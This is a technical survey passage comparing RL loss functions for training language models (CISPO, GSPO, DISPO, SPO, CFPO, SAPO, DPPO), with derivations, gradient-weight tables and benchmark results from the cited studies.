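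In the first comparison, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems graded by a checker, changing only the loss. The data could be up to eight updates old. GSPO and CISPO had much higher performance ceilings than DAPO, and CISPO did slightly better than GSPO late in training. The baseline with DAPO's loss became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, while the version with CISPO stayed stable for about 7,000.

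They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Replacing CISPO with DAPO's loss now left the ceiling about the same and lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. If both runs had the same midpoint, then at four times the midpoint compute CISPO would have achieved 94% of its total gain and DAPO 92%.

Numerical precision may explain much of the change. Khatri and colleagues took the denominator of the ratio from the generation software, so any training-inference mismatch affected the ratio directly. The ScaleRL recipe reduces this mismatch by computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision. In an earlier test, that fix alone had raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and Khatri and colleagues report that it helps GRPO- and DAPO-style losses most. DAPO's clip was probably masking tokens because of numerical noise,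 so reducing that noise left less for CISPO to improve.

They still recommend CISPO because it is easier to tune. DAPO's performance ceiling rose and then fell as they increased $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$, so a poor choice lowered final performance as well as slowing training. CISPO gave much the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8. Few tokens can have reached caps that high, so the insensitivity is less surprising, but it does suggest that a strict cap is unnecessary when the data are only a few updates old.

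GSPO worked poorly at first with clip limits on the order of $10^{-4}$, the scale that Zheng and colleagues had used. Limits of 0.004 or 0.005 worked well, and small changes around them made little difference. In the worked example above, a range of 0.004 would mask almost nothing, so heavy masking doesn't seem essential to GSPO. (Khatri and colleagues' data were staler, so their ratios probably varied more than in the example.)

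GSPO was also less stable than the Qwen team's results suggest. Several runs diverged partway through. Restarting from a checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model, but not for Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model of the kind that GSPO was supposed to stabilise. Khatri and colleagues checked their implementation and found no errors. With CISPO, the ScaleRL recipe trained Scout for about 50,000 GPU-hours and the smaller model for 100,000 without such problems.

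The study also weakens the case for judging a loss by the policy's entropy. Two ScaleRL runs with different batch sizes had almost identical entropy at each step, yet the run with the larger batches did much better on outside benchmarks. Entropy fell in every experiment, including the successful ones. Collapse to near-identical responses is still harmful, but above that point higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean better results.

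### Separate limits for good and bad tokens in GPPO and DISPO

CISPO applies the same cap to tokens with positive and negative advantages. Two other methods also avoid masking, but their limits depend on the sign of the advantage.

In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model at the Chinese company Kuaishou with Gradient-Preserving clipping Policy Optimization (GPPO). They share MiniMax's concern about rare tokens and add that PPO masks bad tokens whose ratio is below the lower limit, so the model may have to sample similar mistakes repeatedly before it unlearns them.

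GPPO keeps PPO's min but multiplies the clip's endpoints by $r/\operatorname{sg}(r)$. This factor equals 1, so the objective's value doesn't change, but the factor's gradient is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. A token clipped at the upper limit therefore gets the weight $(1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})A$, and one clipped at the lower limit gets $(1-\epsilon_{\text{low}})A$. All other tokens keep the weight $rA$, including those with negative advantage and very large ratios.

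In *DISPO*, Karaman, Rawal and colleagues (2026) at Cornell University and Amazon gave CISPO separate upper and lower limits on the ratio for correct and incorrect responses. They studied the four limits by training Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, using a checker to grade the answers. To test the limits for correct responses, they started from a version that gave every token a ratio of 1 and ignored incorrect responses, while for the other two limits they started from the full method.

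| Token | Change to the ratio in its weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good, $r>1$ | allow it above 1 | faster learning and rising entropy, then a gradual decline |
| Good, $r<1$ | allow it below 1 | a smaller gain and falling entropy |
| Bad, $r>1$ | hold it at 1 | sudden collapse into repetitive text |
| Bad, $r<1$ | hold it at 1 | responses shrink to almost nothing |

The last row is consistent with REINFORCE's failures on stale data, since holding the ratio at 1 gives a bad token the same weight as REINFORCE does. The third row is harder to reconcile with earlier results for TOPR, which also caps the ratio at 1 for bad responses but trained stably in Le Roux and colleagues' experiment. However, TOPR uses one ratio per response, and that experiment made only a single pass over stored data.

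Karaman and colleagues suggest that both failures help to explain why CISPO collapsed in other researchers' tests. Their thresholds are inconsistent. They report in one place that CISPO collapsed whenever $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ was below 100, and in another that it failed when the setting for bad tokens was below 1. The first claim conflicts with Khatri and colleagues' stable runs at caps of 4 to 8. The failures may depend on the model, the training software or the age of the data.

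For the main comparison they ran CISPO with $\epsilon_{\text{low}}=1$ and $\epsilon_{\text{high}}=100$, which is close to having no limits at all. DISPO used the same limits for bad tokens, but kept the ratio for good tokens between 0.8 and 11. With these settings for CISPO and DISPO, and $\epsilon=0.2$ for GPPO, the weights are:

| | $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ | $r=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A=+1$, GPPO | +0.5 | +1 | +1.2 |
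| $A=+1$, CISPO (nearly unclipped) | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| $A=+1$, DISPO | +0.8 | +1 | +1.5 |
| $A=-1$, GPPO | −0.8 | −1 | −1.5 |
| $A=-1$, CISPO (nearly unclipped) | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| $A=-1$, DISPO | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

DISPO and this version of CISPO differ in only one of the six cases, a good token that has become less likely. Ratios above 11 should be rare, so most of DISPO's improvement over CISPO presumably comes from pushing such tokens back up more strongly. The accuracies on AIME 2024, in per cent, were:

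| Model | DAPO | CISPO | DISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.3 | 43.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 50.2 | 55.4 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 45.8 | 48.5 | 53.8 |

The methods rank in the same order on all three models, which is better evidence than a single run. The gaps were smaller on MATH-500, an easier benchmark, where the 14-billion-parameter model scored 91.9, 93.2 and 94.6. But Karaman and colleagues were testing their own method. They chose its limits after studying how each one affected training on the 14-billion-parameter model, while DAPO ran with its published settings. Entropy rose under DAPO and DISPO and fell under CISPO, although CISPO was more accurate than DAPO.

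GPPO holds the weight of a bad token at −0.8 however rare the token becomes. That is close to the −1 that made responses shrink to nothing in DISPO's experiments, yet Su and colleagues report better and more stable results than with Clip-Higher, using checkers for mathematics and code. Their final model's score of 90.5% on AIME 2024 is weak evidence for GPPO itself, because they had first fine-tuned the model on 1.5 million solutions from a stronger one.

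### Objectives in model reports

In 2025, developers of open-weight models reported using different objectives from this family. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, Alibaba used GSPO for its latest Qwen3 models that summer, and MiniMax used CISPO for M1. Khatri and colleagues describe the recipe for Mistral's Magistral as similar to DAPO. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with the squared loss covered in the previous section.

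Papers from 2026 still differ in which objective they use. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trained agents to write peer reviews and rebuttals with GSPO, citing the instability of mixture-of-experts models under GRPO. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which is about mathematical proofs, includes CISPO among its objectives because its performance levelled off at a high value in earlier comparisons.

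MiniMax-M1 is the closest of these cases to RLHF. Its training included mathematics, programming and logic problems, and it also used generative reward models to score responses to general questions and creative writing tasks. CISPO can therefore work in a large run that includes learned rewards, but MiniMax's comparison with GRPO and DAPO covered only mathematics.

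## Smooth penalties in place of the clip in SPO, CFPO and SAPO

PPO's clip sets a token's gradient to zero once its ratio has moved too far, while CISPO keeps pushing the ratio further out at a capped strength, so neither pulls it back. The rollback variant of Wang and colleagues pulls it back by reversing the weight on masked tokens. Simple Policy Optimization (SPO) does the same with one quadratic formula and no clip, and Clipping-Free Policy Optimization (CFPO) applies that formula to language models. Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization (SAPO) also drops the clip, but its weights fade towards zero instead of reversing.

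### SPO's quadratic penalty

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, replaced PPO's policy term with

$$J_{\text{SPO}}=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[r_tA_t-\frac{|A_t|}{2\epsilon}(r_t-1)^2\Big].$$

The first part is the unclipped surrogate, and the second is a penalty that grows with the square of the ratio's distance from 1. The derivative with respect to $r$ is $A-|A|(r-1)/\epsilon$, and $\nabla r=r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so the gradient weight is

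$$w=r\Big(A-\frac{|A|(r-1)}{\epsilon}\Big).$$

The bracket is zero at $r=1+\operatorname{sign}(A)\,\epsilon$. The objective is a downward-opening parabola in $r$, so this is its maximum. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the maximum is at 1.2 for a good token and 0.8 for a bad one, the same ratios at which PPO's mask takes effect.

| | $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ | $r=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A=+1$, SPO | +1.75 | +1 | −2.25 |
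| $A=+1$, PPO | +0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| $A=-1$, SPO | +0.75 | −1 | −5.25 |
| $A=-1$, PPO | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |

SPO pushes the good token at $r=1.5$ back down and the bad token at $r=0.5$ back up, because both have moved past their boundaries. In the other two cases, where the ratio has moved the wrong way for its advantage, both losses push in the same direction, but SPO pushes 3.5 times as hard.

SPO also differs from PPO inside the clip range, because SPO's gradient weakens as the ratio moves from 1 towards the boundary. A good token at $r=1.1$ has a weight of 0.55 under SPO and 1.1 under PPO. SPO therefore tends to learn more slowly than PPO at the same learning rate, which affects the comparisons below.

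### The total variation argument

The average of $|r-1|$ over the sampler's tokens is twice the total variation distance. Xie and colleagues therefore start by maximising the average of $rA$ while keeping the average of $|r-1|$ at or below $\epsilon$. For a single token, the solution is to move the ratio to the limit, $1+\epsilon$ or $1-\epsilon$. They then look for a smooth function whose maximum is at that point, and the quadratic is one. If every sampled token reached its maximum, the total variation distance would be $\epsilon/2$, or 0.1 at the usual setting.

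Xie and colleagues prefer TV to KL because, by Pinsker's inequality, a suitably chosen TV limit allows every policy that a KL limit allows, and others. They prove that the best policy in the larger set has at least as high a lower bound on improvement as the best policy in the smaller set, but a higher lower bound doesn't imply a higher reward.

The quadratic penalty doesn't measure total variation in any case. As Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, show, its average over the sampler's tokens is a *chi-squared* penalty weighted by advantage:

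$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[|A(a)|(r-1)^2\big]=\sum_a|A(a)|\,\frac{\big(\pi_\theta(a)-\mu(a)\big)^2}{\mu(a)}.$$

Dividing by $\mu(a)$ makes the penalty for changes to rare tokens very large. The penalty for a rise of 0.01 in probability is 4,000 times as large for a token that starts at 0.0001 as for one that starts at 0.4, although both rises change total variation by the same amount.

Like PPO, SPO doesn't account for tokens that the sampler didn't draw. Its penalty is zero in the earlier three-token example because the sampled token's ratio stays at 1.

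### What the size of the advantage changes

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, write that scaling the penalty by $|A|$ lets larger advantages permit proportionally larger updates. This is true of the first gradient step, where the weight is simply $A$, but not of how far the ratio can go. Factor $|A|$ out of the objective, and each token contributes

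$$|A|\Big(\operatorname{sign}(A)\,r-\frac{(r-1)^2}{2\epsilon}\Big).$$

The bracket contains only the sign of the advantage, so tokens with advantages of 0.1 and 3 both have their maximum at $r=1.2$. Without $|A|$ in the penalty, the maximum would be at $1+\epsilon A$, which is 1.6 for an advantage of 3. APA works more like this, since its target log-ratio is proportional to the advantage.

The size of the advantage instead affects which tokens reach their boundaries. Tokens share parameters, so they can't all do so, and when their updates conflict, those with large advantages take priority. Xie and colleagues compared SPO with a quadratic that uses only the advantage's sign. That version reached the boundary faster but raised the surrogate $rA$ less, because it gave samples with small advantages as much weight as those with large ones.

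Yao, Zhou and colleagues point out a practical benefit of fixing the boundary, which is that rescaling the rewards doesn't change the trust region. The drawback is that a token with zero advantage has no penalty. If every response to a prompt gets the same reward, other updates can change the probabilities of the tokens in those responses, and SPO does nothing to limit the change.

### Rare tokens with very large ratios

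Suppose the sampler gave a good token probability 0.0001 and the trainer now gives it 0.01. The ratio is 100, and with $A=+1$ and $\epsilon=0.2$ the weight is

$$w=100\Big(1-\frac{99}{0.2}\Big)=-49{,}400.$$

PPO would mask this token. For a bad token at the same ratio, SPO's weight is −49,600 and PPO's is −100. Removing the clip makes PPO's problem with large negative weights much worse and extends it to good tokens. The shift these weights correct is one percentage point of probability.

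The penalty makes such ratios less likely, because it starts pulling a token's ratio back long before it reaches $r=100$. But a ratio can jump in a single step when a mixture-of-experts model changes its routing, and it can be large from the start if the data are stale or if the generation and training software compute different probabilities for the same token.

*Gradient-norm clipping*, a common safeguard, rescales the whole batch's gradient when its length exceeds a limit. This would prevent a huge step, but the one token would still dominate the step's direction, and every other token's contribution would shrink. The AdamW optimiser also limits the immediate step, because it scales down updates using a running average of squared gradients. At the settings in the CFPO experiments, however, a spike would stay in that average for hundreds of steps and shrink the ordinary updates that followed.

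Çağatan and colleagues don't discuss weights of this size. They list no gradient-norm limit, but unlisted settings follow the training software's defaults, so a limit may have been active. Their fraction of out-of-range ratios stayed low, but a few tokens could still have been extreme.

SPO pulls back strongly on tokens that have become too likely, but only weakly on tokens whose probability has fallen almost to zero. At $r=0.01$, a bad token gets a weight of only +0.04, because the factor $r$ shrinks the correction as the token's probability falls.

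### SPO on simulated robots

Xie and colleagues tested SPO on simulated robots and Atari games with built-in rewards before anyone had tried it on language models. On six robot tasks with three-layer policy networks, PPO and SPO each had the higher return on three. With seven layers, SPO had the higher return on all six. In these deeper networks, PPO's largest batch average of $|r-1|$ during training was between 113 and about 4,000, while SPO's stayed below 0.2.

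This shows that the penalty can control ratios where the clip fails. However, the comparison kept PPO's settings fixed as the networks grew. Engstrom and colleagues had found that PPO needed much smaller learning rates without the clip than with it, so a smaller learning rate might have made PPO work in the deeper networks too.

### CFPO with a learned reward model

For RLHF, Çağatan and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Llama3-8B against a learned reward model, with two responses per prompt and leave-one-out advantages. Their baseline, which they call RLOO, used the same advantages with PPO's clipped loss, so it isn't the unclipped RLOO described earlier. CFPO changed only the policy loss. Each batch held 512 items and each gradient step used 64, so there were at least eight steps per batch, enough for ratios to move away from 1.

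GPT-4.1 judged answers for Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two chat benchmarks. AlpacaEval's length-controlled score corrects for judges' preference for long answers. IFEval tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check. The last column averages six tests of general capability, including mathematics and common-sense questions.

| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | IFEval | Capability average |
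|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 6.5 | 5.22 | 3.52 | 59.59 | 60.3 |
| Clipped loss | 21.8 | 7.25 | 18.17 | 47.00 | 53.1 |
| Clipped loss, no KL penalty | 22.1 | 8.15 | 16.39 | 44.12 | 50.5 |
| CFPO | 20.1 | 11.26 | 17.08 | 55.64 | 57.7 |
| CFPO, no KL penalty | 22.5 | 11.55 | 16.08 | 54.20 | 57.2 |

Neither loss is consistently better on Arena-Hard, and all four trained models scored between 7.86 and 8.04 on MT-Bench, a third chat benchmark. The clipped loss has slightly higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval, but CFPO's length-controlled win rates are 3 to 4 points higher. The training curves show that responses grew longer with the clipped loss as the learned reward rose, while CFPO's stayed about the same length.

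Both methods reduced the model's general capability somewhat. Its average score fell by 12% to 16% from the starting model with the clipped loss and by 4% to 5% with CFPO. Most of the drop came from three tests. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 43.5% with the clipped loss and to 54.2% with CFPO. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed under either loss, and scores on grade-school mathematics improved more with the clipped loss and KL penalty than with CFPO.

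CFPO may have optimised the reward less, rather than reducing reward hacking as Çağatan and colleagues conclude from the results. Its reward rose more gradually, and a policy that has moved less against an imperfect reward model has had less opportunity to exploit it. The clipped loss might do as well with a lower learning rate or a KL coefficient above the default of 0.0001. Comparing the methods at equal reward, or at equal KL divergence from the starting model, would show whether CFPO is a better loss or only a slower one. The paper reports neither comparison and no repeated runs, so the results support CFPO as a safer default at these settings more than as a better objective in general.

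### Reusing samples up to 16 times

In the reasoning experiments, Çağatan and colleagues used an answer checker and trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 mathematics problems with GRPO's group advantages, three responses per problem and no KL penalty. They increased the optimisation pressure by making 2, 4, 8 or 16 passes over each batch, taking several gradient steps on the same samples. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 in per cent, with GRPO's clipped loss before the slash and CFPO after it.

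| Starting model | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 50.6 / 51.4 | 55.8 / 57.4 | 12.0 / 53.0 | 7.4 / 38.0 |
| 3B base | 64.2 / 63.4 | 64.8 / 61.6 | 46.2 / 59.4 | 22.0 / 60.4 |
| 7B base | 73.0 / 70.4 | 72.2 / 71.1 | 71.0 / 72.2 | 0.2 / 20.6 |
| 1.5B Instruct | 58.0 / 54.4 | 54.4 / 53.4 | 37.0 / 52.4 | 10.0 / 50.0 |
| 3B Instruct | 65.6 / 65.8 | 61.2 / 67.4 | 45.0 / 66.0 | 8.0 / 55.8 |
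| 7B Instruct | 75.0 / 75.8 | 77.4 / 77.2 | 76.4 / 76.8 | 8.0 / 75.8 |

With two or four passes, the choice of loss makes little consistent difference. With eight, GRPO is much worse on the four smaller models, and with 16 it collapses on all six. CFPO stays stable for more passes but also breaks down on two of the base models at 16. No model does better at 16 passes than at its best lower setting, so although CFPO tolerates more reuse, reusing data this heavily doesn't improve accuracy. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) also treats reuse for up to 16 updates as a stress test and notes that reuse lowers performance.

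CFPO's results look worse on GSM8K. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model scored 28.0% after eight passes and 2.0% after 16, so its training had started to go wrong before this was visible on MATH500. Çağatan and colleagues attribute CFPO's lower GSM8K scores on base models to weaker instruction-following, since those models more often left answers incomplete or switched language. Yet the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, which already followed instructions, also scored 4 to 7 points lower with CFPO than with GRPO at two to eight passes.

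### Set-ups in which the clip never triggers

The two libraries in these experiments, TRL and verl, create stale data in different ways. The verl library can split a batch into minibatches and take a step on each, so ratios move away from 1 even in a single pass. TRL's GRPO implementation takes one step on the whole batch, so its ratios differ from 1 only if it reuses the samples. A training recipe can therefore cause clipping in verl but not in TRL, even with the same clip range.

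With one pass and no minibatches, every ratio is 1, so CFPO's gradient is identical to GRPO's. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that clipping can be enabled in this setting without taking effect. An experiment run this way therefore can't test the merits of either loss.

Çağatan and colleagues used verl to compare the two sources of staleness on the 3-billion-parameter base model, again with a checker. Splitting each batch into up to eight minibatches did not cause collapse by itself, but making about eight passes over each batch did. The two effects add up. Four passes were otherwise safe, but GRPO could collapse at four when batches were split into more minibatches.

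The KL divergence between successive policies was about the same for GRPO and CFPO throughout, so CFPO was more stable without staying closer to the previous policy on average. The trust-region explanation doesn't easily account for this. CFPO may be more stable because it prevents a few extreme changes that barely affect the average, or because its weights inside the clip range are smaller.

A much larger test separates the effect of old data from that of repeated data. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) generated enough responses in one go for 1,024 updates, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them, with a checker providing the reward. With the usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, GRPO masked more and more tokens and its accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, it learned faster but then collapsed.

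Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to responses with negative advantages. They looked for tokens in these responses whose ratio had fallen below a threshold such as 0.0001. Masking the tokens that came after these helped, but masking the low-ratio tokens themselves didn't. Once the trainer almost never produces the start of a response, it also almost never reaches the contexts of the later tokens. The ratios of those later tokens can still be close to 1, so they keep their full gradient. This happens because all per-token surrogates leave out the prefix correction.

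SPO's penalty would probably not prevent this failure, though Tian and colleagues didn't test it. At $r=0.0001$, the restoring weight on the nearly extinct token is about +0.0004, and the later tokens get almost the same weights as in GRPO. Tian and colleagues instead mask the whole of any negative response that contains such a token. With this rule, four rounds of generation were enough to match or exceed standard GRPO's accuracy on four of five models, and training was 1.53 times as fast on average.

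### SAPO's soft gate

Alibaba's Qwen team, which had developed GSPO, took a different approach to removing the clip a few months later. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, replaced the ratio in the surrogate with an S-shaped function of it:

$$J_{\text{SAPO}}=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\frac{4}{\tau}\,\sigma\big(\tau(r_t-1)\big)A_t\Big],\qquad w=r_tA_t\cdot4p_t(1-p_t),\quad p_t=\sigma\big(\tau(r_t-1)\big).$$

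The factor $4p(1-p)$ is the *gate*. It equals 1 at $r=1$ and falls smoothly towards zero on both sides. The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how quickly it falls and, confusingly, a higher temperature gives a narrower gate. The weight always has the same sign as the advantage, so SAPO never pulls an overshooting token back, but the weight is bounded. At $\tau=1$ and $A=+1$, the largest weight is about 1.57, and a token at $r=10$ has a weight of 0.005.

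Gao and colleagues use a temperature of 1 for positive advantages and 1.05 for negative ones. Lowering a sampled token's probability raises the logits of all the other tokens, most of which are wrong in any given context, and they argue that this makes negative updates less stable. But each of the other logits rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so the logits of very rare tokens rise very little.

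The next table gives SAPO's weights at these temperatures and at the much higher ones that a later study preferred.

| | $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ | $r=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A=+1$, temperature 1 | +0.47 | +1 | +1.41 |
| $A=+1$, temperature 10 | +0.013 | +1 | +0.040 |
| $A=-1$, temperature 1.05 | −0.47 | −1 | −1.40 |
| $A=-1$, temperature 12 | −0.005 | −1 | −0.015 |

At the original temperatures, the gate hardly affects ordinary tokens, so SAPO is close to the unclipped surrogate with protection against outliers. Gao and colleagues prove that SAPO acts like a smooth version of GSPO when log-ratios vary little within a response. But GSPO's clip range extended only a few ten-thousandths on each side, and SAPO's gate is practically flat over that range, so the two methods restrict updates very differently.

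Gao and colleagues tested SAPO by training a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems with checkable answers, taking four gradient steps per batch. GSPO and GRPO with Routing Replay both collapsed early, while SAPO stayed stable longer and reached higher accuracy on three competition benchmarks. GSPO had been stable in the Qwen team's earlier report on the same base model, so its stability evidently depends on details of the set-up. Khatri and colleagues' failed GSPO runs also suggest this. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that every method may eventually become unstable. The team also used SAPO to train its Qwen3-VL models on text and image tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, and SAPO again did better than the other two methods for the same compute.

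The temperature ablation is harder to believe. Training was most stable with a negative temperature of 1.05, less so with 1.0 and least with 0.95. Between 1.05 and 1.0, the weight of a bad token differs by less than 1% at $r=1.5$ and by 18% at $r=5$. Rare tokens with large ratios could therefore explain the result, but so could random differences between runs, and the paper reports no repeats.

### One-sided gates and other gate functions

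SAPO's gate weakens useful corrections along with harmful updates. If a bad token has become five times as likely, PPO gives it a weight of −5, while SAPO gives it about −0.29. *MASPO* (2026) reports that training collapsed when SAPO was used on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with verifiable rewards. Applying the gate only to updates that move the ratio further from 1 prevented the collapse. This fits the DISPO experiments, where weakening updates on bad tokens with ratios above 1 led to repetitive text. However, *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the gate keeps some learning signal from outlier tokens instead of discarding it all.

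The gate's exact shape seems to matter less than its width. Denisov, Glazyrina and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Gate Functions in Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, compared SAPO's sigmoid with three other S-shaped functions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, with two updates per batch and a reward that combined an answer check with a check of the response's format. Accuracies in per cent were:

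| Loss | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 80.3 | 56.6 | 3.3 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 58.6 | 8.3 |
| SAPO, sigmoid | 82.2 | 57.8 | 8.3 |
| SAPO, error function | 82.7 | 56.2 | 10.0 |
| SAPO, arctangent | 82.3 | 55.8 | 5.0 |
| SAPO, softsign | 82.8 | 57.2 | 5.0 |

All four gates scored slightly higher than GRPO on GSM8K and lower on MATH500, where two of them scored below the untrained model. The AIME scores are consistent with a set of 60 problems, and if so, the error function gate solved only one more problem than GRPO.

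The comparison also does not separate the effect of a function's shape from that of its width, because the same temperature gives each function a different width. At a temperature of 10 and a ratio of 1.1, the sigmoid gate keeps 79% of a token's weight, the error function 61%, the arctangent 50% and softsign 35%.

Temperature had a clearer effect. Denisov and colleagues got the best rewards at temperatures of 10 for positive advantages and 12 for negative ones, about ten times the values Gao and colleagues used. Training with the error-function gate collapsed at temperatures near 1. At a temperature of 10, the sigmoid gate keeps 42% of a token's weight at ratios of 0.8 and 1.2, so the best setting reduces gradients over much the same range as PPO's usual clip.

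## Limits on the shift of the whole distribution in DPPO

PPO's clip, SPO's penalty and SAPO's gate all measure a token's change by its probability ratio. Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio suits language models poorly because their large vocabularies contain many rare tokens. Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), keeps PPO's mask but applies it when too much probability has moved within the next-token distribution.

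### The ratio as a one-sample estimate

The average of $|r-1|$ is twice the total variation distance, so PPO's clip in effect estimates that distance from a single sampled token. Qi and colleagues give two examples in which this estimate fails.

| Sampler's probability | Trainer's probability | Ratio | Probability moved | PPO's clip, $\epsilon=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | blocks a further rise |
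| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | allows a further fall |

The second token has moved 19 times as much probability as the first, but only the first is outside the clip range.

To see how noisy the estimate is, suppose the sampler gives one token probability 0.99 and 100 others 0.0001 each. The trainer lowers the first to 0.80 and splits the difference equally among the others, raising each to 0.002, a ratio of 20. The total variation distance is 0.19, and $|r-1|$ averages 0.38. A single sample gives $|r-1|$ as 0.19 in 99% of cases and 19 in the other 1%. The ratio is therefore within PPO's clip range in 99% of samples, despite the large shift.

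The error depends on the token's probability, because the clip allows a shift of $\epsilon$ times that probability. When Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO, most of the tokens that the clip masked had probabilities below 0.15. Yao, Zhou and colleagues found that tokens with a probability of at most 0.01 together made up 7.8% of those sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

Qi and colleagues also listed the tokens that GRPO clipped most often on Qwen3-4B-Base. The lists contain many numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since". Qi and colleagues take this as evidence that the clip holds back tokens important for reasoning. But the lists are ranked by raw count and also include "the" and the comma, so they partly reflect how common each token is. The share of each token's occurrences that GRPO clipped would be better evidence.

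### A bound for text of finite length

TRPO's bound is infinite without a discount factor, so Qi and colleagues derive one for responses of at most $T$ tokens. They start from an exact identity:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\sum_t(r_t-1)\prod_{j>t}r_j\Big].$$

Each term measures the effect of changing the choice at token $t$ when earlier tokens come from the sampler and later ones are reweighted to match the trainer. The surrogate $L'$ omits the product over later tokens. Its gradient has the usual form, with $R$ in place of the advantage.

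Dropping the product causes an error only if the policy has changed both at token $t$ and afterwards. Let $D_{\max}$ be the largest total variation distance at any prefix. The average of $|r_t-1|$ is then at most $2D_{\max}$, and the distributions over the rest of the response differ in total variation by at most $(T-t)D_{\max}$. Multiplying the two effects and adding them over all positions gives

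$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\;\ge\;L'-2R_{\max}\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward.

Like TRPO's bound, this one is far too strict to use directly. The surrogate can increase by at most $2R_{\max}TD_{\max}$, so the penalty exceeds any possible gain once $D_{\max}$ is above $1/(T-1)$, which is about 0.001 when $T$ is 1,000 tokens. DPPO's usual thresholds, 0.15 and 0.2, are far above this.

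Qi and colleagues also prove a version of the bound with the penalty $4R_{\max}\bar D$, where $\bar D$ is the expected sum of the distances along a response. They consider it more suitable for long responses because it avoids the factor of $T^2$. The surrogate can gain at most $2R_{\max}\bar D$, half the penalty, so this version can never guarantee an improvement and only limits how much worse the policy can become. The theory gives a reason to control total variation, but the choice of threshold is based on experiments.

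### The DPPO mask

DPPO maximises the average of $\sum_t M_tr_tA_t$, with

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A_t(r_t-1)>0 \text{ and } D_t>\delta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$D_t$ is the total variation or KL divergence between the sampler's and trainer's next-token distributions. Replacing $D_t>\delta$ with $|r_t-1|>\epsilon$ gives PPO's mask. As in PPO, DPPO's mask never removes the gradient of an update that moves the ratio back towards 1.

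Computing $D_t$ exactly requires both distributions over the whole vocabulary at every position, which takes too much memory. The *binary approximation* treats all tokens except the sampled one as a single alternative, so the total variation distance becomes $|\mu(y_t\mid s_t)-\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)|$. The *top-K approximation* keeps the sampler's $K$ most probable tokens and the sampled token separate, and merges the rest. Qi and colleagues used $K=20$, the most that their generation software returns. Both approximations are lower bounds because merging tokens can only hide changes within the merged group. The top-K version misses little, since in one RLHF run the 20 most probable tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps.

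The next table compares gradient weights for PPO with $\epsilon=0.2$ and binary DPPO with a total variation threshold of 0.15.

| Sampler's probability | Trainer's probability | $A$ | PPO | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | +1 | 0 | +100 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | −1 | −0.81 | 0 |

The two methods agree on all six standard cases, because a token with probability 0.4 stays within DPPO's limit for ratios from 0.625 to 1.375. In general, the binary mask is PPO's mask with a clip range of $\delta/\mu$, which is wide for rare tokens and narrow for common ones. A bad token that starts with a probability below 0.15 can't fall by 0.15, so DPPO never masks it.

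One drawback is that DPPO still multiplies the gradient by the ratio, so a rare token that PPO would have masked can now have a very large weight, such as the +100 above. In their larger runs, Qi and colleagues capped the ratio in the weight at 5 for every method.

The binary version still uses only the sampled token, although its estimate is steadier than the ratio. In the 101-token example, it gives the correct distance of 0.19 in 99% of samples. In the earlier example, where the sampled token stayed at 0.4 while the other two changed from 0.3 each to 0.6 and 0, it gives a distance of zero.

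### Which losses collapsed on solvable problems

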